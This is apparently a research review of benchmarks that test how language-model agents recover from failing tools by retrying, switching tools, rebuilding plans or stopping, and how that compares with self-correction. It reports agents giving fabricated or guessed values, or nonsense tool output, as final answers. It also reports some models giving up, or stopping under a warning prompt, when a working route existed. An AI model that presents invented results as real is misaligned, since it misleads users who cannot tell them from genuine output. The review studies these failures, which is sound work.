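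### Swapping a tool or rebuilding the plan

Some backup plans need much more planning than others. *C-World* (2026), which generates test environments for agents, includes a case similar to the flight example. An agent looking for flights from San Francisco to New York called a tool named `search_flights` and received a 404 error. It switched to a tool of the same name from another provider and kept the rest of its plan, whereas an agent that has lost `function_987` has to assemble a new sequence. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell systematic replanning from simple substitution when a benchmark doesn't map all the possible solutions.

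Newer models can do more than substitute, at least when they can see all their tools. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets travel-planning tasks in which some tools combine the work of several smaller ones, much as `book_trip` does. Every tool has a price, and the agent must reach the goal as cheaply as possible. When a tool became unavailable during the task and the agent was notified, the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only about 5 to 10%.

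The scoring was also strict, counting a run only if the agent's calls exactly matched the cheapest route, so an agent that recovered by a more expensive route would have failed. But the agent had the full list of available tools and their prices at every step. The result is therefore comparable to those for the short lists in *Hell or High Water*, where Qwen also did well, and not to those for the version with thousands of functions. Losses grew considerably when the researchers withdrew tools several times in one task.

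*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment that can distinguish switching tools from persisting with the same one. It assigns each task to one of three situations: the original route still works if the agent retries, the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, or no route works. Any call to a working tool also has a 40% chance of going wrong, up to five such faults per task. If the situations were not controlled, an agent that retries everything could look skilled simply because the faults happened to clear.

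Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and accuracy fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. These scores combine the tasks that needed a retry with those that needed a switch, so we can't tell from them whether any model was good at one and bad at the other. The researchers used the impossible tasks only for training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

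They also added five alternative tools to a set of customer-service tasks. Under faults, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 20.1% to 31.9%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 33.3% to 39.4%. Even small models apparently made some use of the alternative tools, although in many of these tasks the fault would have been temporary, so a retry could also have worked.

### Longer tasks with many more tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a large tool collection with much longer tasks. Its 327 questions are about the records of a simulated shop. In one, the agent is given only the number of a delivery attempt and has to find the account used to pay for the purchase. One solution takes eight calls, going from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, the return request, the review of that request, the refund, the payment authorization, the payment record and finally the account.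 Every question needs at least five calls, and the agent has 100 steps to search for tools, call them and answer.

Of the 1,665 tools, 185 do useful work. Another 925 are unreliable variants of these, labeled as unreliable in their descriptions. The remaining 555 are decoys, three for each working tool, which appear only when the researchers block something. An agent can search for tools that accept the information it has, produce the information it needs, or both.

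Before each run, a program lists the valid routes and chooses which tools to block. In the main setting it aims to leave a single route open. Whenever a search would have returned a blocked tool, the agent receives its three decoys instead:

- One fails with an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable".
- One returns a nonsensical value without any error, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- One does a related but different job, such as returning the status of an order when the agent needs the status of a refund, and its description is accurate.

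The first two look just like the original tool until the agent calls them. Unlike in *Hell or High Water*, the program picks the blocked tools in advance, so an agent may start on the open route by chance and never encounter the fault.

The tasks were hard even with nothing blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 77.1%, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 52.2% and GPT-5.4 at 51.9%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 19.0%, compared with 64.0% without faults in *Hell or High Water*.

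GPT-5.4 fell to around 30% when the researchers left one route open, and to 11.4% when they made that route the longest one. The square of its unblocked score is 27%, so the 30% is again close to what we would expect if the agent had to succeed twice. The comparison is looser here because the agent can find the open route without finding a blocked one first.

The fall in accuracy for the longest route suggests that *Hell or High Water* found no penalty for longer backups only because its backups were so short. But some of the fall comes from length alone, since accuracy was also lower on longer tasks when nothing was blocked.

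Asking agents to keep trying helped little. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues stepped in up to five times per run when an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, telling it that the answer appeared wrong and asking it to keep exploring. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points and stayed far below their unblocked scores. A real user couldn't offer this help without already knowing the answer, so simply prompting an agent to try harder would presumably achieve even less.

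### Tools that agents found and did not use

Failures in the shop tasks had a different immediate cause from those in the database tasks. Liu and colleagues looked at the calls in failed runs that brought the agent no closer to the answer. In 71.1% of these cases under blocking, the agent had already found at least one tool that would have moved it forward. The description of an agent that has a useful alternative but doesn't use it therefore fits this benchmark much better than *Hell or High Water*, where it fits at most a quarter of the failures.

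The search systems explain part of the contrast. Liu and colleagues deliberately made useful tools easy to find. In a check with one-step tasks, even the small Qwen3-8B had the correct tool in its search results 92.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues' search returned at most nine functions from a collection of thousands. The two studies also used different units, since one classified whole runs and the other single calls. Finding a tool that brings the agent one step closer is also easier than finding the particular function that completes a backup.

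Agents tended to use whatever they had found most recently. When a route was blocked, 63.6% of the unhelpful calls went to tools from recent searches. In 43.2% of cases where a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier. Forgetting was only part of the problem. After an agent had left a working route, a useful tool reappeared in its recent search results in 53.4% of cases, and agents still often did not use it.

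Agents showed the same weakness when no tools were blocked. They had a useful tool available in 78.0% of cases, slightly more often than under blocking. In more than 70% of the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in these unblocked runs, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never recovered. Blocking a tool appears to expose a general difficulty with long plans, which is an argument against treating the drop in accuracy as a measure of a distinct backup ability. However, the unblocked runs included the 925 unreliable variants, so they were not entirely free of tool problems.

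### What agents did with the decoys

When a tool was blocked, the agents almost never called decoys that did a different job. These made up at most 3% of the decoys any model called, and GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 never called one. The models could evidently read a description well enough to reject a tool that didn't fit.

When a tool returned an explicit error, no agent passed the error message to another tool as if it were data. But agents sometimes went on to search for tools that would use the output the failed tool should have returned. They had recognized that the call failed but had not given up the route that depended on it.

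Every model tested was least accurate when the researchers used only decoys that silently returned nonsense. Across the four models they examined, agents passed the false value on to a later call in 42.2% of cases. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3.

In one run, GPT-5.4 reached the last step and called a tool for the account number. The tool returned "error: endpoint temporarily unavailable." GPT-5.4 then called a nearly identical tool, received "aaabbbundefined", and gave that as its final answer. It responded to the explicit error by switching tools, as a good backup planner might, but failed because it didn't detect that the second result was nonsense. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would record a failure to recover and wouldn't show that the agent had switched tools.

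### How the failed runs ended

The table shows how failed runs most often ended for each of the four models that Liu and colleagues analysed. These did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which performed best without blocking.

| Model | Most common ending of a failed run under blocking | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Says that it can't determine the answer | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value as the answer | 65.9% |
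| Llama 3.3 70B | Gives a wrong value as the answer | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching without reaching an answer | 85.1% |

GPT-5.4's usual ending is the most honest of these, but it was still a mistake, because a route was always open and the prompt included a guarantee that a solution existed. The wrong values from DeepSeek and Llama are worse for users, who can't tell them from real results. Some of these values were invented or guessed, which counts as fabrication, and others were copied from real tool outputs that answered a different question.

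Each model's failures most often ended the same way whether or not a route was blocked. With nothing blocked, GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching in 90.8%. These habits therefore seem to depend more on the model than on the fault, and an agent that reports honestly after a tool failure may simply be one that gives up easily on any hard task.

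## Tests that set a model's own errors beside failures of its tools

The blocking experiments did not measure how well the same agents fix their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested only external errors. Scoring the same models on both kinds of error can show whether one model is better at fixing its own calls while another is better at handling a broken tool.

### Errors planted in a half-finished task

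*CRITICTOOL*, Huang and colleagues' benchmark, comes closest to this design. The researchers took correct records of agents at work from two older benchmarks, cut each record off at a random step and inserted an error there. The tested model reads the record and continues from there. In the flight example, it might see that `book_trip` has just received a date in the past (an internal error) or that a correct call has timed out (an external one).

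The benchmark has four main scores, two for each kind of error:

- **Reflect** (internal) measures whether the model notices that the last call was wrong and names the type of error. Some records contain no error, so a model that suspects everything loses points.
- **Correct** (internal) measures whether the model's next call uses the right tool and the right arguments.
- **Retry** (external) measures whether the model's first response is to repeat the failed call exactly.
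- **Skip/Finish** (external) measures whether the model takes the expected way out when the fault persists, either skipping to the next subtask or ending the task. Part of this score, called Break, records only whether the model stopped repeating the call.

The table shows results for the 11 general-purpose models. The ranks in brackets are not from the paper, but follow from its scores.

| Model | Correct: right tool | Retry | Break | Skip/Finish: right action |
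|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.1 (1) | 21.0 | 92.1 | 53.7 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 (2) | 38.2 | 56.3 | 22.1 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6 (3) | 36.9 | 91.8 | 52.7 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 (4) | 63.1 | 91.2 | 51.6 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 (5) | 50.9 | 73.6 | 25.0 (9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 (6) | 28.4 | 83.1 | 42.3 (5) |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.8 (7) | 31.8 | 74.7 | 27.1 (8) |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 (8) | 10.4 | 89.5 | 52.2 (3) |
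| Llama 3 70B | 69.1 (9) | 32.3 | 73.2 | 27.7 (7) |
| Ministral 8B | 67.2 (10) | 50.1 | 59.0 | 17.0 (11) |
| GLM-4 9B | 59.0 (11) | 17.9 | 89.2 | 35.1 (6) |

Claude 3.5 scored 13.5 points higher than GPT-3.5 at correcting calls but 30 points lower at moving on from a failed tool. Chance can't explain this reversal, because the 30-point gap is based on 424 cases of external failure. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the rankings on the two skills is 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without Claude 3.5, it is 0.61. Eleven models are too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero.

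The meaning of the reversal is less clear. Claude kept repeating the failed call in almost half of the external cases. In a second version of the test, models wrote out their reasoning before each call, and Claude's Break score on the original cases rose from 57.2 to 94.4, so it could usually stop repeating the call when it reasoned first. But it still took the expected next action in only 36.9% of cases, compared with 63.5% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o stopped repeating the call every time and took the expected action in 47.6%. With written reasoning, the two models that were best at correcting calls ranked ninth and tenth at Skip/Finish.

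The scoring may partly explain the low scores, because it compares the model's first new action with a single expected one. A model that stops and asks for help scores zero if the expected action was to continue with the next subtask, so a low score may reflect a different judgment about when to stop. A model that found a substitute tool would also score zero, but substitutes were probably rare because the original tasks mostly listed only the tools they needed.

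The two external scores don't measure a single ability either, and the correlation between their rankings of the models is −0.46. GPT-3.5 was the least likely to retry and the third best at moving on, while Ministral was the third most likely to retry and the worst at moving on. Some models seem to be more persistent than others, which helps with one score and hurts the other. The Finish score also depends only on whether the model ended the task, so an invented final answer could earn the same credit as an honest report.

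### Own errors that need a different tool

Comparing the internal errors with each other comes closer to testing backup planning. If the record shows a call to a tool that doesn't exist, the model has to find another tool, much as it would after a blocked route, whereas a wrong parameter name only requires it to rewrite the call.

All 11 models did worse when they had to find another tool than when they had to fix a parameter name. On average, they corrected 53% of calls to invented tools and 83% of calls with wrong parameter names. GPT-4o's rates were 70.4% and 92.8%. It identified 97.7% of the invented tools as errors, so failing to notice them doesn't explain its difficulty. The gap between the two kinds of correction fits the graph model, in which replacing a tool is a different operation from changing its inputs.

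However, models that were good at one of these corrections were usually good at the other (the correlation between the rankings is 0.77), so replacing a tool looks more like a harder version of the same skill than a separate skill. Replacing a tool may be harder partly because, when the error is a wrong parameter name, the record already contains the right tool's name, which the model can copy.

The graph model also predicts that a longer tool list will hurt rerouting more than it hurts fixing calls. *CRITICTOOL* includes harder variants of its cases, which combine changes such as extra tools, long irrelevant context and vaguer documentation. On average, these variants lowered the Correct score in the table by 4.2 points and the Skip/Finish score by 3.3. The smaller drop in Skip/Finish doesn't count against the prediction, because moving on to the next subtask doesn't require a search for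 another route.

The "own" errors in this benchmark are also not quite the models' own, because GPT-4o wrote many of them by imitating mistakes the researchers had observed, and every model had to fix the same set. When Huang and colleagues looked at errors that arose naturally on four older benchmarks, GPT-4o recovered from only 17 to 54% of them, depending on the benchmark. A model may more easily spot a mistake it wouldn't have made itself, in which case the planted errors overstate how well models self-correct.

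### A broken tool with a ready-made replacement

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested whether models choose a substitute. They gave 12 models 300 unfinished tasks in which a tool had just returned an error indicating that it was broken. The tool list also contained a new tool that did the same job under a different name. In one task, `FetchAirQualityAPI` fails and `GetAtmosphericPollutionData` is available.

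The model writes only its next step, and another model sorts that step into one of five classes. Replace means calling the designated substitute, Alter means using some other reasonable tool, and Retry means calling the broken tool again. The remaining classes are Refuse, which never exceeded 2%, and Other, which covers everything else, including calls to irrelevant tools.

The last two columns of the table are from the benchmark's ordinary planning tasks. In one, the model chooses its next one to three steps, and in the other it writes a complete plan before acting.

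| Model | Replace | Alter | Retry | Next steps correct | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 60.2% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 74.7% | 19.0% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.1% |
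| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.7% | 22.0% | 7.3% | 59.9% | 22.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 57.0% | 29.0% | 9.0% | 49.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 33.3% | 7.0% | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 66.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 57.6% | 19.5% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 37.7% | 38.3% | 15.7% | 38.8% | 8.4% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the designated substitute (Replace) in fewer than 45% of cases. In the other cases, GPT-4o mostly used a different tool (Alter), while Gemini 2.5 Flash often called the broken one again. Sun and colleagues treat Replace as the best response, but they also instruct the judge to count Alter as correct. With both counted, GPT-4o responded acceptably in 88.6% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 72.6%, so most of GPT-4o's apparent weakness comes from counting only Replace.

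Models that planned their next steps well also tended to choose the substitute, with a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings. The clearest exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which beat Qwen3-VL-235B on both ordinary planning tasks but chose the substitute far less often, and remains 22 points behind even if Alter is also counted. Handling a broken tool therefore depends on something besides ordinary planning. The other factor could just be a tendency to retry, and because ordinary planning isn't self-correction, this comparison doesn't show whether backup planning is separate from self-correction.

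The benchmark's nearest measure of self-correction is a separate experiment in which six open models reviewed and revised their own plans. When they had a list of error types to check against, their whole plans improved by 13 to 29 percentage points. The models that gained most also tended to choose the substitute most often (a correlation of 0.77), as we would expect if one ability lay behind both. But the correlation fell to 0.24 without the list, and six models is a very small sample. Reviewing a single next step with the list didn't help any of the models, and one lost 17 points, partly because models abandoned correct steps.

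The ranking of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B reversed again when the right response was to refuse. The researchers tested this with 100 tasks in which they removed the necessary tools and prohibited workarounds. Gemini refused in 72% of these, while Qwen, which was better at switching to a substitute, refused in only 7%. A single disposition could explain both of Qwen's results, since a model that always finds something to try will do well when a substitute exists and badly when it doesn't. But GPT-5 chose the substitute in 76.3% of cases and refused in 75%, so a model can be good at switching without being bad at stopping.

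### What a single step leaves untested

Choosing the substitute is a small part of backup planning. For Replace, the judge checks only whether the model called the right tool name, so a call with wrong arguments would still count. No tool runs, so the model never has to deal with what the new tool returns.

The substitute also has the same function as the broken tool and takes similar inputs, so the rest of the plan can stay the same. The high Replace scores are therefore compatible with the large losses in *Hell or High Water*, where the agent had to find and assemble the other route.

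The test also counts every retry as a failure. That is reasonable when the message indicates that the tool is broken, but an agent that retried once and then switched would get the same result as one that retried forever. *CRITICTOOL* instead gives credit for an immediate retry. A model that always retried first would score 100% on *CRITICTOOL*'s Retry measure and zero on the other benchmark's broken-tool task, even though its ability to plan was the same in both.

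### Self-reflection when tools are unreliable

Another way to compare the two abilities is to give an agent a self-correction method and see whether it handles tool failures better. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared a plain agent using ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with one built on Reflexion, in which an agent writes itself lessons after a failure. Both agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and did 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping.

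Gupta reworded the tasks to different degrees and made some tool calls fail. Under the heaviest rewording, the plain agent succeeded in 90.0% of runs and the Reflexion agent in 86.3%, averaged over runs with and without faults. The plain agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met (80.9%), while the Reflexion agent recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%) and made more extra calls. Gupta concludes that simpler agents hold up better under stress and that self-reflection may worsen the effects of faults.

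The samples are too small to support this. Under the stated design, each success rate comes from 80 runs, so the gap between the rates is about three runs. The difference in recovery is larger, but if the two agents were equally good, a difference that large would still arise by chance more than one time in ten. The 80 runs also repeat the same 20 tasks, so they provide less information than runs on 80 different tasks would.

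A larger version of the experiment would still provide little evidence about backup planning. Half of the injected faults were timeouts and temporary rate limits, which a retry can clear, and the rest were incomplete, outdated or wrongly formatted data. Gupta did not add substitute tools. The study also did not measure whether Reflexion helped the agent fix its own mistakes. With the original wording, both agents succeeded in more than 96% of runs, which left almost no room for improvement.

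### How well models correct themselves

Earlier research suggests that self-correction is also hard, though comparisons like these can make it look like the easier task. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the *CRITICTOOL* team) asked models to review their answers without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because it replaced many correct answers with wrong ones.

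Accuracy rose when the researchers instead used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's mathematics score, for example, went from 75.9% to 84.3%. They point out that the original Reflexion experiments relied on similar help. The main problem was that the models couldn't tell whether their answers were right.

Those models are now old, and later results are more favourable. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected them without prompting. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using computers and websites recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors. In 172 of these recoveries, the agent never visibly recognized the error. But Duan and colleagues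 count both undoing a mistake and reaching the goal by another path as recovery, so their total combines self-correction with backup planning.

Tool use gives a model some of the outside information that the 2023 experiments withheld, because a rejected call usually returns an error message. *CRITICTOOL* shows how much these messages matter. A call to a real but unsuitable tool often runs without an error message, and when the record contained such a call, GPT-4o detected the mistake only 23.4% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 10.2%. Both detected more than 90% of calls to invented tools. A comparison of internal and external errors can therefore end up measuring the effect of error messages unless the researchers match the messages.

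Even good feedback doesn't always enable a model to correct its errors. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, a second model that could see the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing it. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the level they could have reached by using all the feedback.

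Failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 63 to 100% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors, depending on the set of questions, both with and without extended reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues then sampled 25 answers from two Llama models and discarded any the model had already given. Accuracy improved but still fell short of the target.

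A model that keeps choosing a rejected answer behaves much like an agent that keeps calling a broken tool. Both have been told that something doesn't work and need to try something else. If the same weakness causes both, some apparent failures of backup planning come from a general difficulty in abandoning a failed approach, which would also limit self-correction. Jiang and colleagues' models had no tools, so testing this would require giving the same models both tasks and checking whether those that keep choosing rejected answers also keep calling broken tools.

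## Experiments that vary how visible and how lasting the fault is

The broken-tool tasks in *Agent Planning Benchmark* used only explicit faults and ended after one step. In *When Tools Fail*, published in June 2026, Zhu and colleagues varied the visibility and duration of faults independently and let the agent continue to the end of the task. They tested nine models on their benchmark, ToolMaze, and warned them in the prompt that tools might fail. On average, the models recovered from 81.4% of explicit transient faults, which one retry clears, but from only 38.1% of explicit permanent ones, which require another route or a justified stop. By itself, this gap could just mean that rerouting is harder than retrying.

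### How ToolMaze works

ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools modelled on real services for finance, travel, shopping, office work and smart homes. Each tool looks up its answers in a fixed table, so it fails only when the researchers make it fail. Two language models built 400 tasks from these tools, first drawing up a graph of tool calls for each task and then writing a user's request to match it. The researchers kept a task only if another model could reconstruct the graph from the request. Because each task started from a graph, the researchers had a list of every valid route.

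The tasks have four levels of route structure, with 100 tasks at each level.

| Level | Other routes | Average calls on a route | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | A substitute for one step, in some cases one tool in place of several | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | A different sequence of several tools in place of the first sequence | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Two or more such choices in one task | 11.0 | 6 |

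The flight example would be a C2 task, because `find_flights` and `reserve_seat` together replace the single tool `book_trip`.

Every task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four combinations of explicit or silent and transient or permanent faults, for a total of 2,000 instances. The fault affects whichever alternative the agent tries first, as in *Hell or High Water*, and the other alternatives keep working. A transient fault affects only the first call.

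Explicit errors in ToolMaze show whether a fault is transient or permanent, because each type has its own set of status codes. An agent that reads the code doesn't have to guess whether a retry will help, so ToolMaze is an easy test of deciding whether to retry.

The silent faults should also be easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write them and told it to make each one detectable through common sense or basic logic alone. Examples include a negative price, a completed booking with no confirmation number, and Beijing listed with the Japanese yen as its currency. However, a silent fault gives no sign of how long it will last.

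### The three measures

Zhu and colleagues score each model on success, recovery and cost:

- Task success rate = runs that succeeded ÷ all runs
- Recovery rate = runs that met the fault and recovered from it ÷ runs that met the fault
- Recovery cost of one run = 1 − c\*/max(c, c\*) if the run succeeded, and 1 if it failed

Here c is the number of tool calls the agent made between the first faulty response and the end of the task, and c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. A model's overall cost is the average over all its runs, counting runs where the agent never encountered the fault as 0.

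Suppose `book_trip` is permanently unavailable. The shortest recovery takes two calls, so c\* is 2. An agent that retries `book_trip` twice before calling the other two tools makes four calls, so its cost is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The cost would be 0 if the agent switched immediately and 1 if it never got the seat. A fourth run that went wrong before reaching any of these tools would count as 0, so the average over the four runs would be (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

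Counting that fourth run as 0 lowers the average cost of models that fail early. With the standard prompt and explicit permanent faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered more often than the smaller Qwen3.5 model (35 billion parameters), at 27.7% against 22.9%, but had a higher average cost, at 0.72 against 0.60. The published rates imply that on the three simpler levels, Qwen never reached the fault in 21% to 38% of runs, while Sonnet nearly always reached it.

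An agent counts as having recovered if it retries after a transient fault, takes another route, or stops when no other route exists. It can recover and still fail the task for another reason. With the standard prompt and explicit transient faults, the small Qwen recovered 75.1% of the time but completed 40.5% of tasks, about the same as the 41.5% it completed with no fault.

### Silent faults and the need to notice them

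The table shows rounded recovery rates with the warning in the prompt.

| Model | Success with no fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 90% | 53% | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 85% | 44% | 65% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 91% | 39% | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 90% | 48% | 29% | 22% |
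| GLM-5.1 | 75% | 75% | 39% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45% | 83% | 34% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45% | 80% | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38% | 81% | 26% | 13% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56% | 58% | 28% | 10% | 12% |

Every model recovered less often when the fault was silent than when it was explicit. The average gap was 53.8 percentage points for transient faults and 20.5 for permanent ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that the gap for permanent faults is smaller partly because recovery was already low when those faults were explicit.

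The gap for transient faults is the more informative of the two. Calling the tool again fixes both explicit and silent transient faults, so most of the difference must come from models failing to notice the silent fault or failing to act on it. ToolMaze doesn't separate these two failures. In one run, a model recognized that the data was corrupt but still called the next tool.

Noticing the fault was not the main obstacle for every model. GPT-5.5 recovered from 65% of silent transient faults, more than twice DeepSeek's rate, but did no better than DeepSeek on explicit permanent faults, which an error message reports. A model can apparently be good at detecting bad data but not at working around a tool that has permanently failed.

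ToolMaze has no human scores for comparison, but *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports them for a related problem, in which tool output has lost some of the evidence the agent needs. People recovered at least a partial answer in 68.3% of the sampled cases, while the best model succeeded in 27.8%. The two figures use different standards of success, but they suggest that damaged output often still contains useful information.

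### How the available routes affect recovery

When a fault is permanent, the only correct response on C1 tasks is to stop, while on the other three levels the agent should switch. Averaging over all four levels hides this difference, so the next table separates the two cases for explicit faults. Its averages are calculated from the published scores and cover Sonnet 4.6 and the six open-weight models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini are discussed later because they responded differently to the warning.

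| Level | Transient, standard prompt | Transient, with warning | Permanent, standard prompt | Permanent, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: no other route | 70% | 87% | 11% | 29% |
| C2: substitute for one step | 68% | 79% | 55% | 61% |
| C3: different sequence | 81% | 87% | 25% | 27% |
| C4: several choices | 61% | 66% | 22% | 24% |

The most useful comparison is between C2 and C3. Tasks at both levels have two valid routes on average, and their lengths are similar. When the backup was a whole sequence instead of a substitute for one step, recovery from permanent faults fell from 61% to 27% with the warning, while recovery from transient faults rose slightly.

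The fall seems to come from having to put a new sequence together, since retrying should also have worked less well if C3 tasks were just harder in general. This is better evidence for a distinct difficulty with rerouting than anything in *Hell or High Water*, where longer backups made no clear difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two levels use different tasks and tools, and an agent partway through one sequence may also have to discard completed work.

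Some models were better at retrying and others at switching. On C1 tasks with the warning, Qwen3.5-35B recovered from 94% of explicit transient faults and GLM-5.1 from 74%. When the fault was permanent and a C2 substitute existed, GLM recovered 71% of the time and Qwen 52%. Under the standard prompt, Qwen was also better at retrying and GLM at switching. But retrying isn't self-correction, so this difference doesn't show that switching and self-correction are separate.

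Zhu and colleagues emphasize that agents did best overall on C2 tasks, although C1 tasks are simpler. The table shows that permanent faults lowered the overall C1 score, because agents rarely stopped even though every later step depended on the missing result.

### What the warning changed

The standard prompt told agents to complete every part of the request and never to report a step as done without a tool result. It didn't mention failures or give permission to stop. The second prompt added that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that different combinations of tools may do the same job. It also told agents to check whether results make sense, and to stop and explain if no available approach could complete a required step.

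The addition to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's task success under explicit transient faults from 49% to 75.5%, close to the 77% it scored when nothing failed. Evidently Sonnet could already retry a call and finish the task, but often didn't until the prompt mentioned failures. Under explicit permanent faults, its success rose much less, from 27% to 39.5%. Under silent faults, it rose from about 6% to 27.8% when the faults were transient and 25.3% when they were permanent, still far below its fault-free score.

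The improvement on permanent faults came mostly from agents learning from the prompt that they were allowed to give up, and partly from better backup planning. In the averages by level, the warning raised recovery by 18 points on tasks where the agent should stop, by 5 where it needed a one-step substitute, and by 2 or 3 at the two higher levels.

The effect was very strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its success rate under explicit permanent faults rose from 30% to 42.5% overall and from 9% to 60% on C1 tasks, but its combined success rate on the other three levels did not improve.

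GPT-5.5 went further with the warning, as its rate of justified stops on C1 tasks rose from 19% to 86% and its recovery on C3 tasks fell from 11% to 5%. A model that stops whenever a tool is permanently unavailable will do well only when no other route exists. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in Liu and colleagues' shop tasks. Sonnet's task success, by contrast, rose by 8 to 15 points at every level, so the warning doesn't push every model towards stopping.

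These changes are much larger than the noise. The fault-free tasks used the standard prompt in both sets of runs, and each model's score on them differed by at most 3.5 points between the sets. But each score for a single level comes from only about 100 runs, so the fall in GPT-5.5's C3 score could be partly due to chance.

In other experiments with ToolMaze's faults, recovery from transient faults also depended on what the agent read. Woo and colleagues added notes to the error messages while the agent was running, and most of the gain came on transient faults. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) reused the transient-fault design on small models and found that the effect of storing a model's weights less precisely changed with the wording of the instructions.

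### Whether recovery grows more slowly with model size

Zhu and colleagues base their claim that recovery is a distinct capability largely on model size. They fitted straight lines to the scores of six open models and found that for every tenfold increase in total parameters, fault-free success rose by 17.85 percentage points and recovery by 4.88, a ratio of 3.66. In their analysis, they write cautiously that recovery appears to be a distinct capability that may need its own training, but in the paper's conclusion they write that the difference "proves" it.

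Six models from four developers are very few for such a fit, and differences in training data and methods could easily produce either slope. The best check is to compare the two Qwen3.5 models, which are of the same generation and differ in size by a factor of about 11. Fault-free success was 41.5% for the small model and 42.0% for the large one with the standard prompt, and 38.0% and 44.5% in the second set of runs. Both differences are far below the 17.85 points that the fitted line predicts, so much of that slope must come from differences between developers.

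Recovery doesn't clearly lag within this pair of models either. Averaged over the four kinds of fault, it was 29.5% for the small model and 29.6% for the large one with the standard prompt, and 32.1% and 35.3% with the warning. Recovery from explicit permanent faults on tasks with another route, the closest measure of backup planning, was 6 to 7 points higher for the large model with either prompt. The samples are too small for a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't suggest that switching improves more slowly than ordinary competence.

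The two slopes also measure different things. Fault-free success requires every step of a task to go right, whereas recovery can be a single decision. Suppose a smaller model gets each step right 85% of the time and a larger one 93%. The larger model's success rate is 8 points higher on a single step, but 27 points higher on a six-step task (65% against 38%). The ratio of these gains is 3.4, close to the one Zhu and colleagues report, even though the example assumes that the models differ in only one ability.

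The way ToolMaze measures recovery probably flattens the second slope further. Weak models often fail before they reach the fault, and those runs don't count towards recovery, so the small Qwen's recovery rate comes disproportionately from tasks it could handle. The recovery rate also averages over faults that most models handle well (explicit and transient) and faults that most hardly handle at all (silent and permanent), which leaves less room for a steady rise with model size.

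A better test would use several sizes of one model family and score retrying, switching and stopping separately. It would also measure self-correction, which ToolMaze doesn't test. Iannillo and colleagues at least compare models of 20 and 120 billion parameters on faults in real tool servers.

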